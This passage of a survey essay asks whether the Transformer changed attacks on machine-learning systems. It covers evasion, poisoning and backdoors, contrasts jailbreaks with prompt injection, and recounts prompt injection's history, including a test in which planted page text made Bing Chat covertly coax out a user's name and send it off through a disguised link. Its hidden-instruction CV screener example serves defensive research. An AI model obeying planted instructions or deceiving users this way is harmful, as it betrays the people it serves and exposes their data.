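# What the Transformer changed about attacks on machine-learning systems

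## Classifiers, Transformers and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field developed around classifiers, which take an input of a fixed kind, such as an email or a photograph, and return one label from a short list. Large language models, which have spread since the early 2020s, read free text, follow instructions in it and write text back. Many also operate other software. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a neural-network design that dates from 2017.

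Researchers disagree about whether this gave attackers new methods or only more opportunities to use old ones. The answer matters for defence, because defenders facing a known threat can draw on two decades of experience of what fails against it. Classifiers also remain in use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that predictive systems, which classify or forecast, still dominated industrial use.

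NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. An access route is one such point, together with what the attacker must know or control to use it. For example, anyone with an email address can send messages to an inbox protected by a spam filter, but an attacker who wants to influence the filter's training must be able to get messages into the training data. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

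*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the attack surface from the attacker, which is useful because one attacker can use several routes. In its example, a person begins as an ordinary user typing prompts, then plants text on a public web page, waits for the system to read it, and uses the result to gain further access.

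Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters, while in a black-box attack he has only the ordinary interface, and grey-box attacks fall in between. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its goal.

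### An ordinary classifier and its attackers

A spam filter gets its input from senders, most of them strangers and some of them hostile. It labels each message "spam" or "not spam", or gives it a score that a threshold turns into one of those labels, and the mail program moves the message accordingly. The recipient sees the outcome, but the sender normally doesn't unless he opens an account with the same provider and writes to himself. Nothing he writes can change the filter's task, and the most he can gain directly from a wrong label is that his message reaches the inbox.

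Anyone who can stand in front of the camera or put a sticker on a road sign can supply input to an image recogniser. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. These attackers do learn the result, because the claim either goes through or does not. Companies also rent out classifiers over the internet. The customer supplies the input and sees the label, sometimes with a confidence score. Scores help an attacker, who can see which small changes to the input raise or lower them.

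All of these systems deploy classifiers, which are models that map a bounded input to one of a fixed set of labels or scores. Researchers had worked out four families of attack on such systems before language models were widely used.

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example, and in the standard formulation it has to stay close to the original:

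$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x'* is the altered input, *f* gives the label the model chooses, and ε (epsilon) is the greatest distance the attacker may move the input.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One variant plants a backdoor. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, in which case it returns the label the attacker chose.

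Privacy attacks target the people whose records trained the model. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the records come from a study of patients with a rare disease, this alone reveals a diagnosis. Reconstruction attacks also recover some of the records' contents.

In model copying, or model extraction, the attacker sends many queries through the model's normal interface and uses the answers to learn its parameters or to build a substitute that performs about as well. Attackers often want the substitute for a further purpose, such as developing evasion attacks in private before trying them on the original. Vassilev and colleagues classify copying as a privacy attack, but it makes sense to count it separately because it harms the model's owner.

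The limit ε has shaped the whole field. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as the typical limit for images, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in its range. A shared limit lets researchers compare attacks and defences by the same standard, but it is somewhat artificial. A secure system must resist changes within ε, but this is not sufficient, because a real attacker can also crop the picture or wear a wig. The limit suits text badly, because a word can only be replaced or left alone, not changed by a small amount, and the sentence should still mean the same afterwards. Rando and colleagues report that researchers studying language models almost always drop the limit and allow any input.

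### How a Transformer computes

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Software first splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. It also encodes each token's position. From then on, the model represents the text as a sequence of vectors, one per position.

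The central operation is attention, by which each position draws on the others. For every position *i* the model computes three further vectors from the one already there: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output at position *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The new vector at position *i* is a weighted sum of the value vectors at all positions. The weight on position *j* is large when the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. The number *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The exponentials make all the weights positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector is about two-thirds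 the value vector at the best match, with some of the other two mixed in.

A full model computes many of these sums in parallel and stacks them in layers, with other calculations between the layers. Models that write text restrict the sum to the current position and those before it, because later tokens do not exist yet.

The attention weights depend only on the vectors. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what that person has permission to do, and this omission matters to an attacker. A developer can put marker tokens around the user's text and train the model to treat the marked text differently, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Experiments are needed to determine how far training can make up for the missing term.

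At the end of 2024, Debar, Laskov and colleagues wrote in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that thorough analyses of the Transformer's own vulnerabilities were still scarce, partly because its components depend on one another so heavily that it is hard to study any of them alone. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that attention is a security flaw.

### From translation model to agent

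Several additions separate the 2017 design from the systems people use now, and each of them let somebody new supply text or data.

Pretraining came first. Developers train a model to predict missing or upcoming tokens in an enormous stock of unlabelled text, much of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need some 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. No team can read that much text, and anyone who publishes on the web may have contributed to it. Pretraining is also expensive, so most organisations start from someone else's model and adapt it with a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. As Debar and colleagues point out, they then have to ask where the model came from, what further training it has had and who supplied the data.

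A model that predicts the next token can generate text by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers found that they could also put the task in that text, such as a request to translate followed by the passage. A prompted model is a language model that receives its task and its input in the same text. Its task is stated each time it is used, whereas a spam filter's task is fixed once training ends.

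Raw pretrained models follow requests unreliably. Instruction tuning improves this by training them on examples of good answers, often followed by a round in which they learn from people's preferences between answers. In the same step, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, which gives attackers a new target. Traditional classifiers have no refusals to overcome, so Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, an attempt to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, to their list of attackers' goals for generative systems. The developer usually also writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the software places before the user's input.

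In retrieval, the software searches a collection or the web for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. Whoever wrote those passages may have no account with the system and may not know that it exists.

An agent is a prompted model that can call tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a code runner. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and appends the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command, until the task is done. The agent acts with its owner's permissions. This creates a danger that security engineers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a program's privileges tricks the program into using them on that person's behalf.

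### Four layers at which something may have changed

A mail-handling agent from 2026 is clearly more exposed to attack than a spam filter from 2004. The Transformer can't be credited with all of that added exposure, because nearly everything else about the two systems differs too.

Google's BERT, from 2018, is a Transformer that developers mostly turned into a classifier by adding a small output stage and training the whole model on labelled examples. A spam filter built on BERT takes one message and returns one label. The same strangers can send it messages, and they learn as little from it as before, so its attack surface is the old one plus the pretraining data. The old attacks apply to such models too. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists backdoors in Transformers that detect toxic comments, and a method for reconstructing training text from Transformer-based classifiers. Rando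 and colleagues contrast today's general-purpose models with the narrow ones of the past and count BERT and the first GPT model among the narrow ones, so they are distinguishing between two uses of the same architecture.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, a year before the Transformer existed, and took it down within 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave by talking to it.

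The claim that the Transformer changed security could refer to a change in the architecture, the training, the interface, or the connections to other systems. Four versions of a mail system show how these layers can change separately.

| System | Architecture | Training | Interface | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spam filter | Simple statistical model | Labelled emails | One message in, one label out | Sorts mail into folders |
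| BERT-style spam filter | Transformer | Pretraining on general text, then labelled emails | One message in, one label out | Sorts mail into folders |
| Chatbot that drafts replies | Transformer | Pretraining, then instruction tuning | Free text in, free text out | None; the user copies the draft |
| Mail agent | Transformer | Pretraining, then instruction tuning, often with practice in using tools | Free text in, including other people's mail; text and commands out | Mailbox, calendar, browser |

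Even neighbouring rows rarely differ in only one layer. The second filter differs from the first in both training and architecture, and the step from chatbot to agent exposes the model to strangers' text and also gives it access to the mailbox. Evidence about the architecture alone has to come from experiments that hold the other layers fixed, which are much less common than demonstrations against finished products.

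A change of interface also affects how well researchers can measure an attack's success. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, which a program can check, but somebody has to judge whether free text is harmful. Researchers often leave this judgement to another language model, and Rando and colleagues warn that it may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attack success rates are therefore less reliable for chatbots than for image recognisers, and comparing the two directly is risky.

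Connecting a model to other software raises ordinary software security problems. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model system as all the components around the model, including the user interface, the databases and the modules that process input and output. Such a system inherits the familiar weaknesses of those components and adds some that are specific to the model. The consequences of the same attack therefore depend on what the model is connected to. Natanzi and Tang note that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

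The layers also suggest different remedies. An operator can reduce a problem in the connections the same day by withdrawing a permission, but fixing a problem in the architecture would have to wait for a new kind of model.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Two attacks on prompted models dominate the literature, and writers often confuse them. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's content rules. Prompt injection gets a model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

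In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who phrases a request to get material the model would normally refuse to produce. This breaks the developer's rules, and any harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

A stranger sends the mail agent's owner a message that includes a sentence asking the agent to forward other messages. When the owner requests a summary of the morning's mail, the software puts the stranger's message into the prompt along with the rest. If the agent complies, the victim is the owner, who did nothing unusual. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system puts an instruction in a document, page or message that the system reads. The attack needs no forbidden content, and forwarding mail is part of the agent's job, so training it to refuse harmful requests may not help.

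The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. In March 2024, he complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application combines a trusted prompt with untrusted input.

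Other authors draw the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection less sharply. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by whether the system's primary user or a third party carries them out, and they give a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt as an example of prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. The two do overlap when a user overrides the developer's instructions to get forbidden content. But the clear cases differ in attacker, victim and remedy, and a model's record against jailbreaks is weak evidence of how it will handle a hostile email.

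Researchers have interpreted these changes in three main ways. The first is that prompted models opened a route of attack that classifiers never had, because anyone whose text reaches the model can try to give it orders. The second is that these are the known threats of machine learning, especially evasion and poisoning, in a medium that gives the attacker more freedom. The third is that the danger lies in what the model is connected to, because a model that strangers can steer does limited harm until somebody connects it to a mailbox, a browser or a database.

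## The case that prompted models opened a new route of attack

The argument for a new route rests on the fact that a prompted model reads its task in the same text as its input, whereas training fixes a classifier's task. In symbols, a classifier computes $f_\theta(x)$ and a prompted model computes $g_\theta(p \oplus x)$. Here *θ* (theta) stands for the model's parameters, *x* for the untrusted input and *p* for the developer's instruction, while ⊕ means joining two pieces of text into one. An attacker who supplies *x'* in place of *x* takes over the task if

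$$g_\theta(p \oplus x') \approx g_\theta(p' \oplus x)$$

The model responds as though the developer had written a different instruction *p'*, which the attacker chose. On this view, ordinary classifiers had no practical counterpart. Evasion changes a classifier's output but leaves its task fixed. Changing the task normally means changing *θ*, which requires access to the training data or the model itself.

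### How prompt injection got its name

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, seems to have reported the problem first. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company found the weakness while using GPT-3 for classification tasks and wrote to OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble described the weakness in an academic paper that September and published its report to OpenAI on the 22nd. This is Preamble's own account, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also credits the first report to Jon Cefalu in May of that year. Selvi called prompt injection a new vulnerability.

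The name came from examples that Riley Goodside posted on 11 September. He asked GPT-3 to translate into French a passage that contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed that order. Goodside then warned the model in his prompt that the passage might try to trick it and told it not to listen, but the attack still worked.

The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He had noticed that developers were building products on GPT-3 by adding a user's text to the end of their own instructions. He also showed that an attacker could get the model to print those instructions, and he imagined future start-ups whose main asset was a carefully written prompt.

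Willison at first hoped developers could fix the problem by sending the model the instructions and the data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

The first public victim was a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to anyone who mentioned remote work. On 15 September, people found that they could give it orders in their tweets, which required no knowledge of machine learning. They got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer and to threaten the president. Hundreds of people tried the attack, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about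 AI failures. The bot soon shut down.

### Orders from people who never use the system

In all these cases the attacker addressed the system directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which the instruction comes from someone other than the user, and named them indirect prompt injection. They showed how an attacker could get an instruction to a model whose owner has never heard of him. He could publish it on a web page and use search-engine tricks to get the page retrieved, send it by email, or hide it in text that people are likely to copy and paste into a chatbot. The first piece of planted text can be short, because it only has to tell the model to fetch a longer one.

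The team tested the idea on chat applications they built on OpenAI's models and gave simulated tools, including web search, a mailbox, an address book and a memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. For these tests they put their instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display, and kept the page on their own computer so that the public would not come across it.

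Planted text steered the models, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when the chatbot read it on a page.

In one test, the planted text contained an instruction for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no method for doing so. One of the researchers, playing a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot answered and then asked about his plans for the next day, his work, and whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it pressed him to follow a link whose address contained the name in disguised form, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. In another test, a hostile message spread like a computer worm when a mail application read it, looked up the owner's contacts and sent it on to them.

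Greshake and colleagues concluded that letting a model process untrusted text it has retrieved is comparable to running a stranger's program. They showed that such attacks were possible in early 2023, but not how often they would succeed. They describe their observations as qualitative, and the mail application was a mock-up with messages they had written themselves. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

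The places where an attacker could put text were mostly familiar. Spam filters had always read strangers' emails, and search engines had ranked strangers' pages for decades while the owners of those pages tried to cheat them. But text placed there could now do more than push a page up the search results. In Greshake and colleagues' test, the text on a page controlled a conversation.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

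Security engineers have dealt with confusion between data and commands before. A database takes commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting in a visitor's text, such as a name to look up. If that text contains the right punctuation, the database treats the first part as the name and the rest as a further command, which might delete a whole table.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a gap for the visitor's text and sends that text separately. The database never interprets the text as a command. The defence doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so it works just as well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

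David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because he kept meeting experienced web engineers who assumed that the two problems were alike. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, an engineer can enforce the boundary between them. Some processors do something similar by tagging each region of memory with its purpose. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give priority to some of the text, or mark the rest as data, but David C regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain.

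Willison had reached much the same position in September 2022, four days after he coined the term. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes another developer's observation that SQL injection results from a syntax mistake and can be removed by correcting it. English prompts have no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough, because somebody will eventually find an attack that gets through. A developer who managed to write a safe prompt would have to retest it with every new version of the model.

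A language model is predicting tokens even when it correctly ignores an order in a document, so the point about the next token does not prove that the problem is permanent. Training can make models obey such orders less often, and experiments will have to show how far training or redesign can go. The argument does show that nobody currently has a guarantee of the kind that parameterised queries give. David C concludes only that the problem "may" never go away.

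He also worries about timing. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and by his account the attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins led to better default settings, and the attack is now rare. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection, for which there is no known equivalent of the parameterised query.

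### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Another argument for a break with the past is that the research has become harder. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. All four have spent years attacking or defending machine-learning systems, and they warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

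Research on attacks against image classifiers usually sets a limit, ε, on how far an attacker may change an image. The limit keeps the altered image close enough to the original that the correct label stays the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would change the classifier's output without fooling it. Jailbreaks have no original input to stay close to. If a model must never produce a certain kind of text, an attacker may use any string to elicit it.

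The output is also hard to judge, because no formal test exists for whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers therefore struggle even to say what counts as a successful attack. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has technically obtained harmful output but learned nothing about the model's weaknesses.

Attacks on images are also easier to automate than attacks on text. A program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, adjust all the pixels and repeat. Such programs found better attacks than people did and consistently found the worst cases. A program can't change a token slightly, and the number of possible strings is practically endless, so automated searches through text do little better than random guessing. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found stronger attacks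 on language models than programs did. Defenders also suffer, because they can't train a model against worst cases that they have no systematic way of finding.

For images, researchers could build certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size will alter the label. Such a proof requires a way to measure the size of a change and a definition of failure, both of which are usually missing for language models.

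Evaluation becomes less reliable as a result. When another language model judges the results, an attack may fool the judge as well as the target, and a defence that resembles the judge will score well for that reason alone. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result.

This only partly supports the idea of a new route. The three difficulties apply most fully to jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, such as getting an agent to send an email, and researchers can check directly whether it happened. Their list of problems that have become harder also includes poisoning and membership inference, which predate large language models, so an attack that has become harder to stop is not necessarily new.

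### Objections to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues record several objections to their position, including that the old problem was a toy problem. Everyone in the field knew that real attackers do not respect a distance limit, but researchers studied the limited version because it was hard enough to be instructive. They could create similar toy problems for language models, for instance by allowing only jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they have mostly chosen to face real attackers. The new problems may therefore look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them.

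If this is right, it weakens the case for novelty, because people who attacked classifiers could always do as they liked. Rando and colleagues do not really dispute this. They answer that demonstrations against real systems are worth publishing when the harm is clear and immediate, but that understanding comes from small, formal problems. One such problem, robustness within a distance limit, remains unsolved after a decade of work. They see little hope for the larger, vaguer problem if the field can't make progress on problems like this.

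Another objection is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to use the label "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but not for pictures of cats, so it must get the context right every time. A language model should never explain how to build explosives, so it can refuse whatever the context. Some researchers have therefore looked for patterns in a model's internal calculations that appear whenever it is about to produce forbidden output, so that they can block them. Rando and colleagues reply that "never" is hard to specify, because a user can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts and combine the answers. They add that similar detectors for adversarial images seemed to work until somebody designed an attack against them, and that researchers have already broken some of the new ones.

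The objection is even weaker for prompt injection. A mail agent that never forwarded mail would be safe but not very useful. Whether it should forward a message depends on who asked, so the agent has to judge context, just as the image classifier does, and attackers forge that context.

Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, or that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that the typical attack now fails more often, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case, which a determined attacker will look for. They also worry that adding more undisclosed safeguards makes systems harder to study without making them safe.

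### A CV screener built twice

A small example shows where the two kinds of system part. An employer wants to hire a junior data analyst and has software to decide which applicants get an interview. In the first version, the software looks for four keywords in each CV and adds up points. It takes the applicant's years of experience, *t*, from a form that the employer checks. With invented weights, the score is

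$$s = 2.0\,x_{\text{Python}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{SQL}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{statistics}} + 1.0\,x_{\text{machine learning}} + 0.5\,t$$

where each *x* is 1 if the keyword appears anywhere in the CV and 0 if it doesn't. Applicants who score 6 or more get an interview. One applicant knows SQL and has worked for a year. He adds the missing keywords in white type on a white background, where the software will find them and a person will not.

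| What the CV contains | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, with one year of experience | 2.0 | Reject |
| The same, plus a hidden "Python" | 4.0 | Reject |
| The same, plus a hidden "statistics" | 5.5 | Reject |
| The same, plus a hidden "machine learning" | 6.5 | Interview |
| The same, plus a hidden sentence telling the software to accept him | 6.5 | Interview |

This is a successful evasion attack. Each keyword changes the score by a fixed amount, and the sentence in the last row doesn't change it because none of its words has any weight. The employer can also calculate in advance that hidden keywords will never bring the total above 6 + 0.5*t*. If the employer raises the threshold to 7, no applicant with less than two years of experience will pass, whatever they hide in their CV.

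In the second version, the employer prompts a model with a description of the job, the question of whether the applicant deserves an interview, and the text of the CV. The same applicant hides a sentence in his CV saying that the criteria for this job have changed and that he meets them. David C uses a similar case to explain prompt injection. If the model takes the sentence as an instruction, the employer's criteria no longer affect the decision. The applicant doesn't need to know which skills the employer values or how much, so he can send the same CV to an employer looking for a nurse.

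The attack may well fail, because the model may ignore the sentence. But the employer has no way to calculate how much such a sentence could help an applicant, and a test on a thousand CVs only covers sentences like the ones tested.

The two versions also differ in what they can return. The first has two possible outputs. If the second may answer freely in 20 tokens, and its vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, the number of possible answers is

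$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

This number overstates the danger, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish that the model would almost never produce. But the rest include many outputs that an applicant might want besides a pass. The model could write him a glowing reference or reveal the employer's criteria. It could also disparage his rivals if the software puts several CVs into one prompt. Unlike with the first version, no one can list all the possible outcomes in advance.

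### When the screener may return only a score

The employer can remove most of this freedom by having the software accept only a whole number from 0 to 10 and discard any other reply. This reduces the 10^94 possible answers to 11, none of which is a glowing reference. The interface sets the number of possible outputs, so an operator can reduce it without replacing the model.

CV screening has become a common test case for such questions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) compares vulnerable and sturdier designs for ten applications, including a screening assistant. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that had to label candidates as no match, potential match or strong match. They gathered 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, matched profiles to suitable jobs, and then tampered with the profiles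 in four ways, including adding direct instructions, invisible keywords and invented experience. An attack counted as successful if it raised the label, and some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Because this experiment uses only three labels, a program can check whether an attack succeeded, which avoids the difficulty of judging free text that Rando and colleagues describe. The screeners were still easy to manipulate. A narrow output limits what an attacker can get, but it doesn't stop the input from replacing the question. An applicant who cheated in the keyword version was still limited by his real experience, while the prompted version may give the top mark to anyone whose sentence the model follows. When the output is only a label, the remaining novelty is that the input can rewrite the task. Preamble's first report, in May 2022, already concerned a model doing classification.

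Real applicants have made little use of it so far. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ for machine-readable text hidden from human readers. Its detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. The paper calls all of these prompt injections, but more than 90% contained only hidden keywords or claims about experience, with no instruction to the model. By its figures, roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

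These numbers are approximate. The team estimated from hand-checked samples that about 14% of the detector's alarms were false. They also checked 100 of the CVs it had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small can't rule out that it missed a few per cent. The study counted attempts but didn't measure whether they got anybody an interview.

Applicants were already hiding text in their CVs in the second half of 2019, when screening by language model was still uncommon. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of the CVs from that period in the longer-running of the two datasets had hidden text, most of it keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection. They also suggest that applicants still prefer keywords because much screening software that contains a language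 model uses it to sort the CV into fields such as skills and education, then compares those fields with the job requirements using fixed rules that match keywords and can't follow instructions.

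## The case that these are known machine-learning threats

Researchers who regard prompt injection as a known threat can point to earlier examples of most of its supposedly new features. Job applicants, for instance, hid keywords in their CVs before employers used language models to read them.

Their argument also has a formal version. Once a developer has settled on an instruction *p*, only the input *x* varies, so a prompted model becomes an ordinary function of its input:

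$$f_p(x) = g_\theta(p \oplus x)$$

An attacker who gets a wrong output by sending *x'* instead of *x* has evaded $f_p$, just as a spammer evades a filter. This is true whether the system got its task from training or from a prompt. Debar and colleagues define an adversarial attack as a subtle change to the input that misleads the model but wouldn't change a person's response. Apart from the word "subtle", a hostile sentence in an email fits this definition, because a human assistant summarising the mail might mention the sentence but wouldn't obey it.

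Guerraoui and Pinot (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion on LLMs*, treat the weakness of language models as a case of the older robustness problem and expect results from other branches of machine learning to help. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic and expect research on language models to repeat an old mistake. For a decade, researchers overestimated new defences because they tested them badly, and other researchers then had to correct the results. The paper uses a recently proposed defence to show how easily this could happen again.

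### Good words in bad email

The spam filters of the early 2000s learned which words were typical of spam and which of legitimate mail. The most popular kind, the naive Bayes filter, gave each word a weight and added the weights up:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th word of the message. A word more common in legitimate mail than in spam adds a negative number to the score, so a spammer who adds enough such words can bring the score below the blocking threshold.

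A spammer first has to find words that will get a message past the filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he tried in 2004 on POPFile, a filter he worked on. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he gave the imaginary spammer feedback through a remote image that revealed whether a message had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked. He considered this attack impractical because a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

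*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reported more worrying results. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but learns them differently, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Their simulated spammer could choose words without any feedback, by picking those much more common in news articles or other public texts than in a public collection of spam, or could send the filter test messages to find out which words lowered the score. Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

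| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word frequencies, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 (after about 3,100 tests) | 20 (after about 4,300 tests) |
| Long search for the best words | 29 (after about 62,000 tests) | 9 (after about 69,000 tests) |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, partly because so much spam already contained them. The different targets may explain some of the difference between Lowd and Meek's results and Graham-Cumming's. The words that best mark one person's mail as legitimate, such as the names of friends, are hard for a stranger to guess. Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on many people's mail, so a single list of words would work against everyone those filters protected.

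Lowd and Meek also found a remedy. The word lists from their searches had gotten between 63% and nearly 100% of the previously blocked spam past the original filters. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before it. They called this experiment preliminary, and the remedy depends on a filter's owner being able to retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

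Like indirect prompt injection, good-word spam reaches the system through a stranger's email and consists of ordinary words. But the filters it targeted responded only to which words were present. A spammer could have shuffled the words he added without changing the score, and the filter would have treated an instruction like any other set of words.

### A misleading sentence in a passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked software that answered questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The best system at the time had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Jia and Liang added a grammatical sentence to each paragraph and asked the same questions again. The average score of sixteen published systems, none of them a Transformer, fell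 from 75% to 36%.

The added sentence resembled the question but did not contradict the right answer, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. For instance, if the question asked who won a prize in one year, the added sentence might name the winner of a different prize in a different year. A human reader would see that the added sentence was irrelevant.

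This attack resembles indirect prompt injection more closely than the spam attacks do. An attacker adds a plain English sentence to a document, and a user who asks an innocent question about the document gets a wrong answer. These systems also received their request in words at the time of use, as a prompted model does.

However, the added sentence contained no instruction. The systems still looked for an answer to the user's question and chose the wrong phrase. The attacker also had to know the question to imitate it. The text that Greshake and colleagues planted, by contrast, made Bing Chat try to get the user's name, although he had only asked about the weather.

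### A photo classifier that counts squares

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed et al., 2018) proposed attacks that make a trained network perform a new task chosen by the attacker, without changing its parameters. These attacks are an exception to the assumption, made in the case for a new route, that changing a classifier's task normally means changing its parameters.

Suppose an attacker wants to use a photo classifier to count squares. He decides that the label "tench" will mean one square, "goldfish" two, and so on. He then puts a small picture of the squares inside a larger pattern of coloured pixels and sends the whole image to the classifier. At first the labels are useless, but he can calculate how to adjust the pattern to make the right label more likely, and repeat this over many examples. Once the pattern works, he can use it with new pictures of squares.

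*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes the aim as finding a pattern for which

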